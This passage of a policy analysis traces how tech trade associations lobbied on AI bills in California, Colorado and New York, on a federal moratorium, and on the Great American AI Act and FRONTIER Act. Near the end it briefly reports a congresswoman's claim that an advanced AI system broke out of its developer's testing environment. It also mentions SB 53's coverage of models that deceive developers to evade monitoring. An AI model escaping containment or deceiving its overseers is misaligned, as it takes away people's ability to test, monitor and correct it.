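Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018, went further. A service workers' union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025). The version before the Senate in August 2025 required developers to evaluate their systems' performance, look for discriminatory effects, and submit to third-party audits. It also required deployers to notify people about automated decisions and let them correct errors and appeal.

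In a letter of 11 August, *Assembly Bill 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), BSA opposed the bill unless it was amended. It still wanted legislators to require risk management programs and impact assessments from both developers and deployers. But it rejected outside audits, arguing that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that audits could expose trade secrets and personal data. It also argued that developers could not predict a system's accuracy or its effects on different groups without knowing how a customer would use it.

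This last claim is too strong, because the maker of a ranking tool can test it for bias before selling it. BSA itself assumes this in its proposal for developers to carry out impact assessments.

Two days later, CCIA and TechNet signed a separate letter, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025). Like BSA, the signatories rejected third-party audits and wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer. They went well beyond BSA on scope and individual rights, asking to exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees, cover only systems that fully replace human decisions, and delete the notice, correction and appeal rights. Under their version, the bank's ranking tool would be exempt if a recruiter made the final choice. BSA did not ask in its letter to delete those rights, although it said it also had views on other parts of the bill.

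The September amendments did not change BSA's position. In BSA's *AB 1018 Amendments Don't Resolve Concerns* (2025), Albright said the bill still covered routine uses of AI and would subject companies that cannot see the final use to "an untested audit regime". Days later, Bauer-Kahan paused the bill until 2026 to allow further talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

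The version of AB 1018 that returned in August 2026 required much less of developers. It dropped their impact assessments and the third-party audits, and mainly required them to give deployers instructions and technical information, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). OCBC, a California business group, still opposed it. On 30 August the Senate ordered the bill to a third reading, the last action listed in CalMatters' *AB 1018*. The two-year session has since ended, so the bill has almost certainly died. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower bill on automated decisions at work, SB 947, according to Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026).

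Colorado meanwhile replaced its 2024 act with SB 26-189, which the legislature passed in less than two weeks and Polis signed on 14 May 2026. Supporters said the bill came out of six months of work by a group Polis had convened, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision and drops the requirement to assess systems for discriminatory results. Developers must still tell deployers about known risks and unsuitable uses.

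BSA objected to Colorado's SB 189 before the first hearing. In BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), Albright said the bill would broaden the law's scope, disrupt existing contracts, and hold developers responsible for decisions outside their control. The next day, in *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), BSA welcomed the simpler disclosure duties and the end of disclosures to the attorney general, but repeated its objections to liability.

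The Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) creates no new private right of action. It sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law. It also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory acts. If the hiring tool discriminated because of its maker's mistake, the maker could not use its contract to pass the cost to the bank. The law is narrower than Albright's statement could suggest, because it does not make developers answer for everything their customers do. Developers would still face more lawsuits, and would have to argue in each one how much of the fault was theirs.

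BSA instead suggested a duty of care, which would require reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, along with a list of actions that would satisfy it. Colorado's 2024 act, which the state was about to repeal, had used a similar approach.

The US Chamber focused on the rules implementing the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked in October that companies have at least twelve months after the rules are final before they must comply. The draft rules would take effect on 1 January 2027.

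### Do members' interests explain the pattern?

The obvious explanation, which fits most of the record, is that BSA accepts rules that suit sellers of business software. It supported duties to assess and document AI systems, which its members could build into their products and procedures, and resisted outside audits and liability for what customers do. The best evidence is its response to SB 26-189, which removed the required assessments. If BSA had simply wanted less regulation, it should have liked that bill more than the 2024 act, but it complained about the liability instead.

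The other signatories fit the explanation too. Lenders, payment companies and hospitals joined the May 2024 letter to Polis, and insurers and staffing agencies joined CalChamber's letter. These businesses buy AI tools and use them on the public, so they had good reason to resist the duties on deployers that BSA was ready to accept.

BSA would say that it was following its usual principle that duties should fall on whoever has the relevant knowledge. In most of these cases, the principle and the commercial interest lead to the same position. Colorado's reporting duty is an exception. It applied to a developer only once the developer had discovered or heard that its system had discriminated, and so had the relevant knowledge. BSA still wanted to remove the duty, which commercial interest explains better than the principle does.

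But members' interests do not fully explain an association's position. Microsoft and Workday publicly backed AB 2930, and BSA still opposed a later version of it. TechNet, which shares several members with BSA, signed the critical letter on Colorado. An association also has to satisfy its other members, and BSA's include no large consumer platforms and few big deployers.

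## Do the associations agree on frontier models and on overriding state law?

The associations largely agree about frontier models, the most capable AI models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Six of the seven objected to at least one of the three main state bills on these models. Most also want federal law to override state AI laws, but they disagree on how much it should override and on whether Congress must first enact its own rules.

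| Measure | BSA's position | Other associations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Listed objections | The US Chamber, CCIA, TechNet, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked for a veto | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Opposed | CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed | Became law |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Opposed | Chamber of Progress opposed; CCIA and TechNet opposed unless amended | Became law |
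| 10-year moratorium (2025) | Described its purpose without endorsing it | The US Chamber, NetChoice and TechNet supported it; CCIA welcomed it | Senate removed it |
| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | Welcomed it as a first draft | NetChoice welcomed it but disliked the audits; TechNet welcomed the debate | Led to the FRONTIER Act |

### California and New York

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The June 2024 version required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training such a model and to be able to shut it down completely. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify their compliance to a new state agency every year, under penalty of perjury.

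BSA (2024) objected to nearly every part of the bill in its letter of 11 June, though it never used the word "oppose". It argued that California should regulate risky uses instead of a type of model, and that a developer cannot take responsibility for what other companies later build from its model. It also complained that the requirements far exceeded those of the EU AI Act, whose duties on general-purpose models BSA had tried to limit in 2022 and 2023.

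Five other associations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, and he did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent on 22 August, called the requirements premature. NetChoice joined the coalition letter announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). CCIA and TechNet signed California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), which compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. The comparison works for unforeseeable uses, but it works less well for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer can test for that ability before anyone builds on the model.

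The following spring BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress jointly opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Their letter of 12 May, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), mainly argues against duties that apply before a model's release. The signatories wrote that developers improve AI through rapid testing and refinement, so compulsory reviews, annual independent audits and possibly official approval would slow each new version. They argued that start-ups would find the process hardest to afford, and that consumers might be less safe if developers spent their time on checklists that technical progress had already made obsolete. They wanted New York to target specific misuse and enforce existing law instead.

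This is a good argument about ordinary software, which a company can correct after release, but it is much weaker for the harms the RAISE Act addressed. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (October 2025) gives the bill's threshold for "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A later version of the model can't undo such harm. CCIA also complained that the California and New York bills focused on large developers and overlooked risky models from small ones, which is hard to reconcile with the joint letter's warning about start-ups. But start-ups that build on a large developer's model could still suffer if its releases slowed down.

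ITI, TechNet and the US Chamber did not sign the New York letter. After the legislature passed the bill, CCIA and NetChoice (2025) each asked for a veto, and NetChoice again stressed that developers cannot foresee every misuse.

California's second attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 53, was milder than SB 1047. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. BSA opposed it in August 2025, repeating earlier objections and adding that a published protocol could serve as a guide for attackers. The bill at that point also required outside audits from 2030, which BSA called premature because auditors had no settled standards to apply. In September, according to the California State Assembly, Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, which TechNet now lists as a member,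 supported it.

California legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. By the time Newsom signed the bill, neither it nor New York's bill required third-party audits, according to CCIA. New York's bill was still harsher, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations and a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident.

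### The ten-year moratorium

Meanwhile, Congress was considering a moratorium, a fixed period in which states could not enforce their AI laws, even if no federal law replaced them. A House committee put a ten-year version into the 2025 budget bill. Center for American Progress (2025) found that Senator Ted Cruz's version covered all state and local AI laws. When the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal broadband money.

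CCIA (2025) welcomed the House proposal on 13 May as a way to encourage AI deployment. On 9 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many state and local chambers said they "strongly" supported the moratorium. They argued it would give Congress time to adopt tailored rules "as necessary", which left open whether Congress would adopt any. NetChoice also urged the Senate to pass it, saying start-ups could not cope with 50 sets of rules.

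TechNet's *Get the Facts Congressional Pause on State AI Development Laws* was the most detailed defense of the moratorium. TechNet described the measure as a pause on laws about AI development and said states could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and anti-discrimination laws. It also cited its own poll with Morning Consult, in which 76% of voters supported a single national standard for AI development. But the moratorium did not contain a national standard, so the poll is poor evidence that voters wanted the moratorium. TechNet also described the measure as narrower than the Center for American Progress found it to be. Under a ban on all AI-specific rules, a state could still have sued a bank under ordinary discrimination law if the bank's hiring tool rejected too many women, but it could not have enforced a law requiring the bank to assess the tool beforehand. TechNet later applauded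 an agreement between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn on a revised pause.

BSA was more reserved. In a statement of 26 June, BSA (2025) said the pause "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws. Craig Albright then said BSA supported clear national standards, but he neither endorsed nor criticized the pause.

ITI's and Chamber of Progress's views on the moratorium are harder to establish. Neither signed the US Chamber's letter, but nearly all its signatories were chambers of commerce, so their absence is weak evidence of their views. In August 2025 a Chamber of Progress official told Bloomberg Government that lawmakers should not be driving innovation out of their state, which is a much weaker position than asking Congress to stop them. ITI was clearer in December, when its chief executive, Jason Oxman, asked for a "clear, preemptive national framework",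 quoted in MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. TechNet called it an important step toward clear and consistent rules.

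### What would preemption be worth?

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He argued that rules that differ between states delay products, shrink markets and raise legal risks, so businesses adopt AI more slowly.

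Extra tax revenue makes up most of the total, at $561 billion. Wagener started from a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He multiplied each year's additional GDP by 17.3%, the usual federal share, and credited all of the resulting revenue to preemption. But Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, not of preemption, so Wagener's calculation only works if AI would add nothing to GDP while state laws remained in force.

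The other $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use among professional services firms by 20%. Since he put the productivity gain from AI at 15%, this would make the firms 3% more productive, and he assumed they would pass on the full saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. This method is more reasonable because it counts only the additional AI use. Applying the assumed 20% to the tax revenue as well would give about $112 billion instead of $561 billion. In another version of the analysis, Wagener put the total benefit at up to $269 billion. State laws may well slow adoption, but these figures are not good evidence of how much.

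### BSA's principle

In January 2026 BSA proposed a compromise in *Preemption With Precision*, written by Albright. When Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach would override state laws on the issue. States could keep legislating on everything else, and Albright gave consumer protection, fraud and workplace protections as examples.

Albright used frontier models as his example. Congress could require developers of models with certain serious risks to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it, broadly as California and New York do. That law would override the corresponding parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Colorado's rules for the bank's hiring tool would stay in force because they deal with a different issue. Albright also suggested a voluntary federal disclosure standard. Companies that met it would be exempt from state transparency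 duties.

BSA had opposed SB 53 five months before it suggested federal duties much like those in the final law. The law was probably easier to accept without the audit requirement, which had been removed. BSA had also said in its August letter that it preferred a single national law, and it argued in January that threats such as weapons of mass destruction are often best handled federally.

Under this principle, somebody has to decide what counts as the same issue, and "frontier model safety" could mean only help with biological weapons or almost anything an advanced model does. Congress could also override a strong state law with a weaker federal one. For example, if Congress required developers only to publish a safety framework, a state might lose the power to require an audit of whether they followed it.

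Under BSA's rule, federal law would override a state law only once Congress had legislated on the same subject. A coalition letter of 28 January, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), instead asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a national framework. Of the seven associations, only CCIA and NetChoice signed, alongside mostly conservative and free-market groups. The signatories said AI would not go unregulated because existing laws and federal agencies would continue to apply. They did not say how long the override should last. Without a firm end date, companies that disliked the state laws would have little reason to help Congress finish the framework.

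### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". BSA welcomed it in *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), but Victoria Espinel repeated the January principle and asked for "appropriate state-level flexibility". TechNet wanted a federal framework that focused on high-risk uses and national security and avoided conflicting state laws. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, praised the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite a legal challenge, according to Broadband Breakfast.

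Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. The draft would also have required third-party audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026).

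The associations welcomed the draft, but NetChoice wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that could expose trade secrets. NetChoice had opposed the RAISE Act a year earlier but applauded the draft's federal standard. BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and said it would offer views on model definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting. Its statement did not mention preemption. TechNet said the draft should advance the debate about national rules but did not comment on any particular duty.

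Critics objected that preemption would remove protections people already had. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Ben Winters said in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) that Congress would create a weak regulatory system while in many cases preventing states from offering protection themselves. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) approved of some of the draft, including transparency for the largest developers, but argued that Congress could pass those parts on their own merits.

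Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. The critics' case was weaker on frontier safety, because the draft required outside audits and the later versions of the 2025 California and New York bills did not. The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws was also weaker on frontier safety, because New York was already amending the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law.

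In its 10 July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA asked for frontier rules that combine a high computing threshold with a test of capabilities. The rules would then cover only models that could give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or with advanced cyberattacks. Developers would report incidents to one national body, with enough time to investigate. BSA's example of a reportable incident was someone stealing a model's weights or modifying them without permission.

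That example is narrower than SB 53, which, in the version BSA had opposed, also covered loss of control that caused harm and models that deceived their developers to evade monitoring. Two weeks after the letter, Representative Erin Houchin said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. A duty limited to tampering with model weights or stealing them might not cover such an escape.

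In the July letter, BSA also asked for a national framework on both the development and the use of AI. In January, Albright had suggested that Congress start with the issues it could agree on, and had said that states could continue to protect consumers and workers. The July letter does not mention a continuing role for states. A federal law on the use of AI could cover hiring and lending, and so override laws like Colorado's, which the June draft would largely have left alone. BSA still wanted Congress to override only "corresponding" state duties, but it was now asking for a federal law on many more issues, which would override many more state laws. This brought BSA close to TechNet's March request for a federal framework covering both high-risk uses and national security.

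The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, turned the frontier-model part of the earlier draft into a separate bill. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Under Section 9(b), states could not add "new substantive obligations" for developers on incident reporting, outside audits or the disclosure of risks. The bill resembled BSA's January proposal in matching the override of state law to the subjects of the federal law. TechNet welcomed the "continued evolution" of the debate and promised to keep working with the sponsors, but did not explicitly endorse the bill.

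### The move to a federal floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaced this override with floor preemption, a federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports remarks by CCIA's Schruers at a Washington conference on 1 December. He said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that a harmonized national approach was what mattered. He warned that conflicting definitions and duties could drive smaller businesses out of some states. He was more open to audits than CCIA had been on New York's bill, saying that lawmakers should first define what an audit measures and could draw on international standards.

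A floor would not guarantee the single standard for all 50 states that Schruers wanted, though he did not reject one outright in the remarks Keith reported. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued on the same panel that Congress could come close to a single standard by matching the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could settle direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted states to keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud.

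A floor also conflicts with BSA's January principle, even though it concerns the issue BSA chose as its example. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, a floor would keep New York's deadline, which BSA's principle would remove.
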